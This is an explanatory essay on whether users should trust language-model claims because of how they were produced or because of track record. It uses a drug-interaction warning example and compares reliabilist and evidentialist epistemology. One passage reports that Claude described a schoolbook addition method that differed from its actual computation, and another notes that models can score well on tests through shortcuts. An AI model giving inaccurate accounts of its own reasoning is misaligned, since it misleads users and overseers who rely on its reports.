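# Trusting AI Outputs: How They Were Produced or How Often They Prove Right

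## What counts as a process and what counts as an outcome?

People who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to decide which of the models' factual claims to believe. They might believe a claim because of how the model produced it, because such claims have usually proved right, or because they tested it themselves. Philosophers were debating reasons like these long before language models existed, and AI researchers face a similar choice when they decide what to reward in training. Both groups talk about "processes" and "outcomes", but they often mean different things by those words.

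Suppose a hospital clinician wants to add the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. She gives a language model the medication list, and the model answers that the two drugs interact dangerously. The claim is true, but she does not know that yet. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, as the International Business Times explained in *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. She could do a direct check, which is a test of this particular claim that does not rely on its source, by looking the pair up in a drug reference. If she has no time, or the reference has no entry for the pair, she needs some other ground, which is a consideration that makes it reasonable to believe the claim.

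### Five things called the process

One candidate for the process is how developers trained the model. A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (the "weights") when its predictions are wrong. This gives the model a broad range of information, including some about drugs. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that information. Developers may train it further on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative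 feedback for the rest. The feedback can come from people's preferences or, in areas like mathematics and programming, from an automatic test of whether the answer is correct.

Human feedback is expensive, and many questions have no answer key, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a problem and a response and returns a number rating the response's quality. Suppose pharmacists read pairs of answers about drug interactions and mark the better one. A reward model trained on those marks learns to give the better answer the higher score, and it can then score answers that no pharmacist has read. Developers use the scores to train the language model further. They can also skip that training, have the language model write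 several answers to one question, and keep the one with the highest score.

Training is an odd reason to trust one particular warning about warfarin. It ended before the clinician typed her question, and the same training shapes every answer the model gives, including the wrong ones.

The computation inside the model is closer to the case at hand, because it is the arithmetic that turned this medication list into this warning. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on research into the internal workings of models. It describes many mechanisms of uneven quality that run in parallel and combine their contributions into one output. The clinician would read the same warning whether it came from mechanisms that track how one drug changes the effect of the other or from a loose association between the word "warfarin" and warnings in general.

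Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, though "written reasoning" is a plainer name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark "in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and chose the coffee bean. For the clinician, the written reasoning might be a paragraph on how each drug acts, ending in the warning.

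A model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of its computation. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case in which Claude added 36 and 59 and got 95. When asked how, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. Researchers who inspected the computation found that Claude had done the sum another way. The case shows that a model's account of a calculation can differ from the calculation itself. It does not settle how far written reasoning departs from the computation, because Claude gave this explanation after the answer, whereas written reasoning comes before the answer and can help the model reach it. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

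In a fourth sense, "process" means the workflow of a larger system built around a model, which can search the web, consult databases and split a job into parts. The research group Ought, for instance, sketched a workflow for the question of whether iron supplements help a given person: clarify the question, search for studies, discard the weak or irrelevant ones, and summarise the rest. People can usually inspect a workflow, because each search leaves a record. This shows them how the parts are arranged, but it doesn't make the model that judges a study irrelevant any less opaque.

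The last sense is how people supervise the model, and AI researchers usually mean this one when they contrast process with outcome. Pharmacists who grade a model's drug answers during training could grade only the final verdict, which is outcome supervision, or every step of the reasoning, which is process supervision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. It defines a process reward as a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one score for each of the T steps, where each score depends on the problem and the steps written so far. If a model names the wrong mechanism for a drug interaction but still concludes that the pair is dangerous, it gets the full outcome reward but loses part of the process reward.

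Supervision and training overlap, since supervision shapes training, but it is useful to distinguish them. Overseers can keep applying a procedure after training ends, for example by having a pharmacist read the model's reasoning before a warning reaches the ward. And a model that received feedback only on its verdicts may still write out its reasoning in tidy steps.

### Three things called the outcome

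The narrowest outcome is whether a particular claim is true. For example, whether warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole interact dangerously does not depend on the model's past performance or on what the clinician does next.

A wider outcome is a source's track record, the share of its past claims of a given kind that proved true. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, came close to measuring one. They gave ChatGPT-5, in the version available in September 2025, the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish hospital and told it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. It produced 726 alerts, which they compared with UpToDate, a drug reference that many clinicians trust. UpToDate listed no interaction at all for 349 of the alerts, nearly half, and put only 80,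 about one in nine, in its two most serious categories.

One in nine is a poor score, but it measures how often the alerts agreed with UpToDate, which may differ from how often they were correct. Ceylan and colleagues describe UpToDate as a comparator, not a definitive standard. They also chose not to count certain drug combinations that doctors prescribe on purpose, so some of the "false" alerts may have named real interactions. A track record of alerts also leaves out the interactions a model fails to mention, and ChatGPT-5 missed 25 that UpToDate rates as major.

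Even a single question can have a success rate, because a model may answer it differently each time it is asked. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put each prompt to three models nine times. The models were older and smaller than the best now available. When asked to judge whether a stated severity fitted a pair of drugs, they answered correctly in 31% to 43% of the repeated runs, depending on the model. A clinician who sees only one run may therefore get a correct answer even though most runs of the same question would have been wrong.

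The broadest outcome is what happens when someone acts on the claim. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a trial involving the same two drugs, though with an ordinary prescribing system that had no language model. When a clinician ordered warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together, an alert appeared, and the order could go through only after a call to the pharmacy. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in a control group. The university's review board nevertheless stopped the trial after six months. Four patients who needed one of the drugs had received it late, though none were harmed.

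The alert in that story was true because the drugs do interact, but in those four cases the patient needed the treatment anyway. A false warning can also be harmless if the clinician switches to another antibiotic that works equally well. So an overseer who rewards a model for what happens to patients is not necessarily rewarding it for making true claims.

### What justification adds to truth

If the clinician believes the warning and it is true, most philosophers would still want to know more before agreeing that she knows the drugs interact. In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, "justification" is the usual name for the support a belief needs, beyond being true, to count as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is confident, for no particular reason,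 that it will land tails. It does, but William did not know that it would. Plato made the same point with a jury that a lawyer tricks into the correct verdict. A clinician who believes the warning only because the model put it in capital letters is in much the same position as that jury.

Justification in this sense does not require an argument. Most people have never defended their belief that five plus five is ten and would struggle to, yet the belief is justified. Justification also does not guarantee truth. A clinician who reads a misprint in a careful drug reference may well have a justified false belief.

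Having good reasons is also not enough, because a person can ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and comes to believe the neighbourhood is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. She has justification for the claim, but her belief is badly formed. Cases like this are one reason philosophers became interested in how beliefs are formed, which they call a "process".

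### Why "process" misleads

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if the kind of process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs, a view now known as process reliabilism. Goldman counts guesswork and wishful thinking as bad processes because they often lead to error, and ordinary perception and memory as good ones because the beliefs they produce are generally true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) uses "truth-ratio" for the proportion of a process's beliefs that are true, which need not reach 1 but must presumably be well above one half. Reliabilism therefore judges processes by their outcomes, though readers who come to it from AI will probably misread it as favoring process over outcome. In AI training, the distinction is whether feedback is given on the steps or on the final answer.

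Two hypothetical models check prescriptions. Developers trained the first on final verdicts alone, and 98% of its warnings are true. Pharmacists graded every step of the second model's work during training, and 70% of its warnings are true. An AI researcher would say that only the second model was trained with process supervision. Other things being equal, a reliabilist would favour believing the first model's warnings, because believing them is the more reliable process.

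A source's track record covers only its past claims, whereas its reliability is a tendency that also concerns claims it has yet to make. The record is evidence of that tendency, and how good the evidence is depends on how much the new case resembles the old ones. Philosophers have also differed over where the process takes place. Goldman, with some hesitation, confined it to events inside the believer's own nervous system, which would exclude the language model. Later philosophers moved that boundary. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines computational reliabilism as the view that a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task exactly when the system is reliable for that task.

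Philosophers sometimes contrast process with track record. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor with a puzzling patient and a model that scores 95% on a diagnostic test. They argue that she cannot judge from the score whether to trust the model on this patient, since a model can do well on tests by relying on shortcuts. She has to ask about the internal process that produced the diagnosis, by which they mean the computation. A reliabilist could reply that the computation matters to the doctor only because some kinds of computation lead to true diagnoses more often than others, so she would still be relying on a success rate.

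The same disagreement applies to the clinician with the warfarin warning. If she knew everything about how the model produced the warning, but nothing about how often warnings produced that way are true, would she have a reason to believe it?

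## Does a belief need a reliable source or good evidence?

For Goldman, the clinician's belief can be justified even if she has no idea how reliable its source is, as long as the belief was formed in a way that tends to produce true beliefs. Evidentialists hold instead that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence, so a success rate that she has never heard of cannot help justify her belief.

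### Goldman's clauses

Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using words like "evidence" or "reason", which need much the same explanation themselves. He thought earlier attempts had failed because they ignored why the person holds the belief. In one example, Humperdink studies with a bogus logician named Elmer Fraud, who teaches that any "or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink applies this rule to such a statement and believes it. One of the parts happens to be "I exist", so anyone who believes the statement is bound to be right, but Humperdink doesn't notice this. His belief is unjustified because of how he came to it.

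So Goldman's theory is about what causes a belief. Under one clause, a belief is justified if it results directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, such as seeing. The clinician's belief that the word "warfarin" is on her screen easily meets this condition.

Reasoning and memory need a different clause, because they start from beliefs the person already has. Even good reasoning can't be expected to reach true conclusions from false premises, so Goldman requires only that enough of the conclusions be true when the inputs are true, which he calls conditional reliability. The inputs must also be justified beliefs. Suppose the clinician adds up a patient's daily doses correctly, but takes one dose from a chart that she only guessed was the right one. Her arithmetic is conditionally reliable, but her belief about the total is unjustified because it rests on a guess.

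The clauses apply backwards through a belief's history until they reach beliefs that did not come from other beliefs. Justification can therefore outlast the memory of the evidence. A pharmacist who read a convincing trial twenty years ago and has forgotten it may still justifiably believe what she learned, though she could not defend it now. Long chains of reasoning are a problem for this account. If each of ten steps goes right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten go right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), yet every step might be reliable enough to satisfy the clause. Goldman conceded the problem in a note, and replied that people had formed their ordinary notion of justification without thinking about such cases.

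Goldman added a condition to handle the case of Jones, who has accurate memories of being seven. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones goes on believing his memories. They come from a reliable process, but he no longer seems justified in believing them. Philosophers call the parents' story a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification.

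In the revised theory, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process and the believer had no other reliable (or conditionally reliable) process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Jones had such a process available, since he could have thought through what his parents told him. Goldman admitted that "available" is vague, but he meant it to cover processes such as recalling old evidence and working out what it implies, not gathering new evidence. So a clinician does not lose her justification for a belief about a drug just because she hasn't checked the drug reference on her shelf.

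### Fit with the evidence

*Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) gives the standard statement of evidentialism. On this view, believing, disbelieving or suspending judgement about a proposition is justified for a person at a given time if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. For instance, nobody has evidence that favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd number, so everyone should suspend judgement about which it is. Evidence includes experiences as well as beliefs, so for someone looking at a green lawn in daylight, the way it looks is evidence that it is green.

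The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people with exactly the same evidence are therefore justified in believing the same things. The reliability of a process makes no difference unless the believer has some evidence that the process is reliable.

Feldman and Conee also hold that whether a belief is justified doesn't depend on how diligently the person looked for evidence. Hilary Kornblith, a critic of this approach, described a headstrong young physicist who presents a theory and is so pleased with himself that he fails to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thought the physicist's belief in his theory was now unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that the physicist may be unpleasant and lack intellectual integrity, but if he never noticed that anyone was objecting, his evidence is the same as it was before the talk. They would presumably say the same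 about a clinician who never asked whether anyone had tested the model. In their view, how to conduct an inquiry is a separate question from what to believe given the evidence one already has.

Feldman and Conee do address people who have good evidence and ignore it, like Ingrid, who believed a neighbourhood was dangerous because of a black cat. Her belief is justified in their sense, but it is not "well-founded". To be well-founded, it would have to be based on supporting evidence she has, and she could not ignore any other evidence she has that undermines that support. Well-foundedness is a better match for Goldman's notion, because both concern how a person came to hold a belief.

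Evidentialists have more trouble than reliabilists explaining why justified beliefs should tend to be true. Feldman and Conee say that good evidence makes a claim probable, but in a sense of "probable" that is itself about evidence. They concede that perhaps no analysis makes the connection to truth as close as one might have hoped. Reliabilists make that connection part of the definition of justification, which is an advantage if one wants justified beliefs about drugs to avoid harming people.

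### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour's best-known case against reliabilism involves Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, in himself or anyone else. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, no image or feeling accompanies the belief. BonJour argues that Norman is not justified in holding this belief even though it comes from a reliable process, so reliability is not enough for justification.

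*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) summarises the easier cases that BonJour presented before Norman's. Samantha, Casper and Maud are all reliable clairvoyants, and each is right about where the President is. But Samantha has evidence that he is somewhere else, Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed, and Maud's friends have given her a great deal of evidence that nobody has such a power. Goldman can say that all three are unjustified because each could have reflected on the evidence against the belief and given it up, whereas Norman has no such evidence.

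BonJour supports the verdict on Norman by imagining that Norman also believes, from ordinary sources, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be rational to bet on the one about the Attorney General.

BonJour also attacked Goldman's condition about available processes. In his example, Cecil, a historian, answers a question correctly by the usual methods. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that is generally right about such questions but would have been wrong about this one. If he had consulted it, he would have dropped his true belief, so the condition seems to make that belief unjustified, which is absurd. Goldman has a fairly good answer, which is that looking into a crystal ball is a way of gathering new evidence, and he did not mean the condition to cover that.

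Norman's case is harder to deal with. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles things on the unreliable list, so people call Norman unjustified even when told that his power works. This may well explain their reaction, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Jack Lyons instead added a requirement that, to be justified, a belief that doesn't come from inference must come from a system that developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. In the story, Norman's power seems to have arrived suddenly, as if from an accident.

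BonJour held that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that Norman neglects it. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that this relies on a highly questionable conception of epistemic responsibility. Hauptli quotes an example from Robert Fogelin that raises the same worry. People can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, although most have never heard of the receptors in their muscles and joints that make this possible. It would be strange to call them irresponsible for not having reflected on those receptors.

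If ordinary people are justified in trusting their senses, evidentialists need to explain why Norman isn't justified in trusting his clairvoyance. Feldman and Conee answer that someone who sees a book has a conscious experience of seeing it and a lifetime of support for trusting such experiences. Different senses agree with one another, and adults teach children the names of the things in front of them. Norman's belief comes with no such experience. Even if his clairvoyance gave him vivid pictures of New York, nothing would have confirmed that they were accurate.

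Keith Lehrer's example of Truetemp is similar, except that the reader knows how his power works. A surgeon implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp doesn't know about the device. He is only slightly puzzled by how often he thinks about the temperature, and he never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, even though a reliable process produced his true belief. It is harder here to blame that judgment on prejudice against the process, because people generally trust thermometers.

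Virtue reliabilists try to say what Truetemp lacks. Sosa, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, defines an intellectual virtue as a competence through which a person would mostly reach the truth and avoid error in a certain field of propositions, under certain conditions. Taken literally, this definition might include Truetemp's device. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* therefore argues that a virtue of this kind is a skill that takes practice, as archery does, and that Truetemp has never practised. But virtue reliabilists also count eyesight as a virtue, and most people can see without being taught. The paper also grants that Truetemp remains a counterexample to plain process reliabilism.

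There are two reasons to be wary of relying on the Truetemp case. *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* compares Truetemp with real people who received new perceptual faculties and needed a long and difficult period of adaptation before they could use them. The paper argues that the surgeon would have had to give Truetemp all the rewired circuitry and skills that such people acquire, and that readers who realise this stop thinking his beliefs are unjustified. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people who had just considered a clear case of knowledge were less willing to credit Truetemp with knowledge than people who saw his case first. The order of the examples has nothing to do with whether Truetemp knows the temperature, so the reaction on its own is fairly weak evidence against reliabilism.

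### The deceived believer

Norman has a reliable source and no evidence. Sosa points out that another well-known case is its mirror image. Imagine someone with exactly the clinician's experiences, memories and habits of reasoning, in a world where a powerful demon has fabricated all of it. There is no hospital and no patient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument like this:

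1. The deceived person's beliefs are no less justified than the clinician's.
2. The processes that produce the deceived person's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is not reliable.

Norman was meant to show that reliability is not enough. The demon is meant to show that it is not even necessary.

Some reliabilists deny that the victim is justified. They compare the victim to someone who breaks a rule out of blameless ignorance, who has an excuse even though the act was wrong. Another reply draws on Timothy Williamson's theory that a person's evidence is just what they know. On this theory, the victim has less evidence than the clinician because the victim knows much less. An evidentialist who accepted it could no longer argue that the two are equally justified because their evidence is the same. But most philosophers who discuss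 the case share the intuition behind the first premise, and the more popular strategy is to accommodate it.

One way is to measure reliability somewhere other than the demon's world. Goldman had already considered a world where a kindly demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but it still seems a poor way to form beliefs. One of Goldman's suggestions was to ask whether a process is reliable in the actual world, wherever the believer lives. Goldman later proposed measuring reliability in "normal worlds", where people's general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception is reliable in normal worlds, so the victim's beliefs can be justified. But clairvoyance is not, so it could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked as well as eyesight does here. The proposal also makes it hard to ask whether the general beliefs that define a normal world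 are justified.

Goldman then tried to distinguish two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified if it comes from a reliable process, and weakly justified if it comes from an unreliable one but the believer is blameless. The victim's beliefs are weakly justified. BonJour objected that this doesn't capture the original intuition, which was that the victim is as justified as anyone else. Sosa added a more unusual case, a victim whose demons choose his beliefs by rolling dice. He believes that he has a splitting headache when he feels nothing, and that a lump of coal is in front of him when what he sees looks like a snowball. He cannot find out that his beliefs come from an unreliable process, so they are weakly justified by Goldman's definition. Yet something is clearly wrong with him that is not wrong with the ordinary victim, who at least believes what his experience suggests.

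Sosa and Juan Comesaña separate two standards instead. A belief is "apt" if it comes from a virtue that is reliable where the believer is, and "adroit" if it comes from one that would have been reliable without the demon. The clinician's beliefs are both, while the victim's are only adroit. On this view, the two are equally justified in one sense, though Goldman doubted that ordinary people switch between two standards when they call a belief justified.

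A few philosophers think reliabilism needs no revision. Baysan argues that it can already count the demon victim's beliefs as justified, if reliability is understood as a disposition. A vase packed in foam is still fragile, and eyesight might likewise remain disposed to produce true beliefs while a demon interferes with it. Madison rejects this reply in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*.

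Most of these repairs have a drawback that matters outside philosophy. They let the victim's beliefs count as justified by making justification depend on how well a process works in some other setting, but a clinician who wants to avoid harming patients needs a source that works in her own hospital.

### A hybrid

Comesaña has also defended evidentialist reliabilism, which combines evidentialism and reliabilism. Roughly, a belief is justified if the person bases it on evidence and forming that type of belief on that type of evidence is a reliable process. If the evidence includes other beliefs, those must be justified too, and the process need only be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs when the beliefs it starts from are true.

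Norman has no evidence for his belief about the President, so the hybrid counts it as unjustified. Truetemp is in the same position, unless a thought that pops into one's head counts as evidence for itself. The victim's experiences are evidence, so the remaining question is whether believing on the basis of them is reliable. Comesaña, using an idea close to Goldman's, answers that "reliable" can mean reliable in the actual world or in the victim's world. In the first sense, the victim is justified.

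Reliabilists may feel that the hybrid concedes too much. Goldman set out to explain justification without mentioning evidence, and the hybrid abandons that aim unless someone can define evidence in independent terms. Feldman and Conee had the opposite complaint about theories of this general kind. They thought that a reliabilist who defines the relevant process as "believing on the basis of fitting evidence" has arrived at evidentialism indirectly. The two views would still give different verdicts in a world where good evidence is mostly misleading, because Feldman and Conee hold that beliefs that fit the evidence would be justified even there.

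### Three versions of the drug warning

Suppose 98% of a model's drug interaction warnings are true. The clinician comes across the model on a terminal in an unfamiliar clinic, with no idea who made it or whether anyone has tested it. She reads the warning about warfarin and believes it.

A reliabilist who treats the model as part of the process will say that she is justified. Sanford Goldberg has argued for a similar extension in the case of human informants. If an informant's own belief falls just short of being justified, Goldberg says, then so does the belief of anyone who takes the informant's word for it, even if they listened perfectly well. Goldman's original theory is harder to apply, because it includes only what happens in the clinician's head. Her process might be "believing what an unfamiliar program displays", which could easily be unreliable even though this program is good.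 (Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem.)

An evidentialist will ask what evidence the clinician has. Feldman and Conee treat testimony from people one has reason to trust as evidence, but she has no reason to trust this program. If she has no other evidence, she should suspend judgement, as with the ducks. A real clinician would usually know more. She might half remember that some antibiotics affect warfarin, or know that clinics are usually careful about the software they install, and either could be enough to justify believing the warning. The hybrid theory gives no clear answer, because the answer depends on whether her evidence is "a warning from this model" or "a warning from some program or other".

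In the reverse situation, only 30% of the model's warnings are true, but it has an excellent reputation. Colleagues the clinician trusts recommend it, and a respectable journal has published a study in its favour. Nobody has noticed that the study contains a serious error.

An evidentialist will say that she is justified in believing the warning, because all her evidence supports it. A reliabilist who includes the model in the process will say that she is not. Goldman's 1979 theory, though also reliabilist, seems to imply that she is justified. She reasons from two beliefs, that the model gave this warning and that its warnings are nearly always true. Her belief about its accuracy is false, but it is justified because she formed it by trusting colleagues and journals, which we can suppose is a generally reliable process. Her inference is conditionally reliable, because its conclusion is usually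 true when both beliefs are, so the conclusion is justified too. Reliabilists therefore disagree about her case, depending on whether they count the model's own workings as part of the process.

In the last version the model is reliable again, and the clinician has good evidence that it is. Then the hospital's IT department announces that the model has developed a fault and is giving random answers. The announcement is wrong, because the fault is in a different product. The clinician reads the announcement but still believes the warning about warfarin.

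She is now in the same position as Jones, and she is unjustified on both theories. Goldman would say that she could have thought about the announcement, and that doing so would have led her to drop the belief. Feldman and Conee would say that her evidence as a whole no longer supports it. A defeater can remove justification even if it is false and the belief it undermines is true.

The announcement removes her reason for thinking that the drugs are dangerous together, but gives her no reason to think that they are safe. Philosophers call this an "undercutting" defeater. If a senior pharmacist had told her that the drugs do not interact, she would have had a "rebutting" defeater, which is evidence that the claim itself is false. After the announcement she should suspend judgement, whereas after talking to the pharmacist she might reasonably believe that the combination is safe.

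Defeaters can be defeated as well. Suppose the IT department sends a correction an hour later and she reads that too. Intuitively, she gets her justification back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lyons and Bob Beddor have both criticised Goldman's condition over cases like this. Thinking about the first announcement alone is still a process available to her, and it would have led her to give up the belief. Feldman and Conee can handle the correction more easily, because they look at her whole body of evidence.

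If the announcement is unread in her inbox, it doesn't count against her on either theory. Evidentialists will say it isn't yet part of her evidence, and Goldman would count opening the email as gathering new evidence. People who thought the young physicist should have listened to his colleague will probably think she should read her email.

### What can count as evidence

Evidentialists hold that the believer must have the evidence, but they need not restrict what that evidence is about. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues that even radically different things can serve as evidence. A track record can serve as evidence for a model's answers. If the clinician reads that pharmacists checked 1,000 of the model's warnings and found 980 true, this supports the next warning. But she cannot create such a record by assuming that each answer is true because the model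 gave it. Philosophers call this circular reasoning bootstrapping.

Facts about how the model produced the warning can be evidence too. She might learn that the developers trained it on an up-to-date drug reference, or that the model looked up this pair of drugs before answering. Feldman (2009) argues that "higher-order" evidence, meaning evidence about the existence or significance of other evidence, can profoundly affect what a person is justified in believing. The warning is her evidence that the drugs interact, and what she learns about the model's record or training affects how much weight the warning deserves.

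So the philosophers' dispute does not correspond to the engineers' choice between rewarding steps and rewarding answers. Of the two models described earlier, the verdict-trained one is right 98% of the time and the step-graded one 70% of the time. If the clinician knows both percentages, reliabilists and evidentialists will both favour the verdict-trained model. If she knows only how each was trained, and has read that grading the steps usually makes a model more accurate, an evidentialist could tell her to prefer the step-graded one. A reliabilist who counts the model as part of the process would still say that believing the verdict-trained model is better justified, because it is right more often, even though the clinician doesn't know that.

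For an evidentialist, knowing how a model produced a warning helps a user when it gives her a reason to believe the warning. If she learns that the model copied it word for word from a reference book she has relied on for years, she has an excellent reason to believe it. A complete printout of the model's arithmetic would also show how it produced the warning, but she would have no idea what to make of it.

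## How far does a track record reach?

Someone who can't interpret a model's arithmetic can still ask how often the model has been right. But a record of 980 true drug warnings out of 1,000 supports the next warning only if it is of the same kind, and every warning belongs to many kinds at once. The warning about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an answer from a language model, an answer from one version of that model with particular settings, an answer about drugs, and an answer about a pair that many textbooks discuss. Each of these groups has its own success rate, and the clinician has to decide which one to use.

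### The generality problem

Philosophers raise this difficulty as an objection to process reliabilism, which holds that a belief's justification depends on how often the kind of process that formed it succeeds. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and this chain belongs to an unlimited number of types. One is forming beliefs by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is judging that a maple is near from the distinctive look of maple leaves, which is much more reliable. A third is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case the window pane, and that type is generally unreliable. Until reliabilists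 specify which type matters, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman make three demands on a solution. First, it must be principled, so reliabilists can't choose a type for each case after deciding what answer they want. That would be like claiming that "the suitable type of horse" wins races, then naming the type once the race is over. Second, the types it selects must have success rates that plausibly match how justified the resulting beliefs are. Third, it must keep to the spirit of reliabilism, which rules out sorting beliefs by whether they are based on good or bad evidence.

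They then argue that every proposal so far fails. Everyday categories of process are too broad, since a hasty glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Scientific categories are too numerous, since a single visual belief comes from an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process, each a scientific kind. Another proposal is that the conversation settles which type of process people mean. This works when a man lists three ways of starting his old car and then calls one of them reliable. But someone who remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby usually has no list of processes in mind. The speaker could also be wrong about the process, and might think that Smith identified a bird from a poor glimpse when she actually recognised its song.

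Conee and Feldman argue that we can't solve this problem by making the type as narrow as possible, so that it includes every feature that helped to cause the belief. In their example, Jones identifies elms by numerology. He counts certain notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. Only an elm would have given him exactly that view of a leaf, so the narrowest type is perfectly reliable and his silly belief counts as justified. Similarly, the process "displaying the claim that warfarin interacts with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole" has never led to a false claim, but the same would be true of a program that displayed nothing else, whatever anyone asked it.

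Evidentialists can state their theory without solving this problem, but they face a version of it as soon as they treat a track record as evidence, because they too must choose which record to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The clinician wants a group of past cases large enough to measure and similar enough to hers to be relevant.

### Lyons's answer

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes letting psychology pick the type. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Someone multiplying two numbers could use any of several algorithms, such as looking up the answer in a huge table, adding the first number to itself repeatedly, or using the digit-by-digit method that children learn at school. Psychologists already debate which tasks people do with the same algorithm, so philosophers can use their results.

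Algorithms alone are too coarse to tell processes apart, because a drunk person and a sober one may reason by the same steps with very different success. So Lyons adds parameters, variables that affect processing across a wide range of inputs in a way that psychological laws describe. Attention, mood and the contrast of an image are parameters, but the day of the week is not. Two beliefs come from the same process if they share the complete algorithm and all the parameter values.

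To keep the types from becoming as narrow as Jones's, Lyons holds that a difference in subject matter alone doesn't make a different process. If no injury could destroy a person's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying the ability to recognise cats, then both abilities use the same algorithm. Smith's process is therefore something like the visual recognition of natural objects, at a certain image size and contrast and with eyesight of a certain sharpness. Looking through a window doesn't make it a different process unless the glass is frosted.

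This has an odd consequence for a birdwatcher who identifies all birds with one algorithm but, without realising it, is much better with some species than others. Lyons accepts that in at least some such cases all her beliefs about birds are equally justified, including those about the species she usually gets wrong. He compares her to someone who "multiplies" by adding, who gets 2 × 2 right but is no more justified in that answer than in the others. He reports that the philosophers Michael Bishop and Klemens Kappel disagree with him about the birdwatcher.

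His theory does well on two of Conee and Feldman's demands, since it is a general rule and its algorithms come from a science independent of epistemology. It is less clear that its verdicts are right.

The multiplication example is persuasive because adding is the wrong method for finding products. A method that works well for herons and badly for gulls seems different, and many people would say that the birdwatcher's beliefs about herons are better justified than those about gulls.

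### One set of weights, many settings

This theory is easier to apply to a language model than to a person in one respect, because engineers can list a model's settings exactly and nobody can do that for a person's mood. But a model's weights, though fixed after training, are not necessarily a single algorithm in Lyons's sense. If Queloz and Beckmann are right that a model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality, different questions may engage different ones. Researchers would have to find out which mechanisms can fail separately, and they can't infer this from human psychology.

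The parameters are easier to study, and they can matter a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, made up of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

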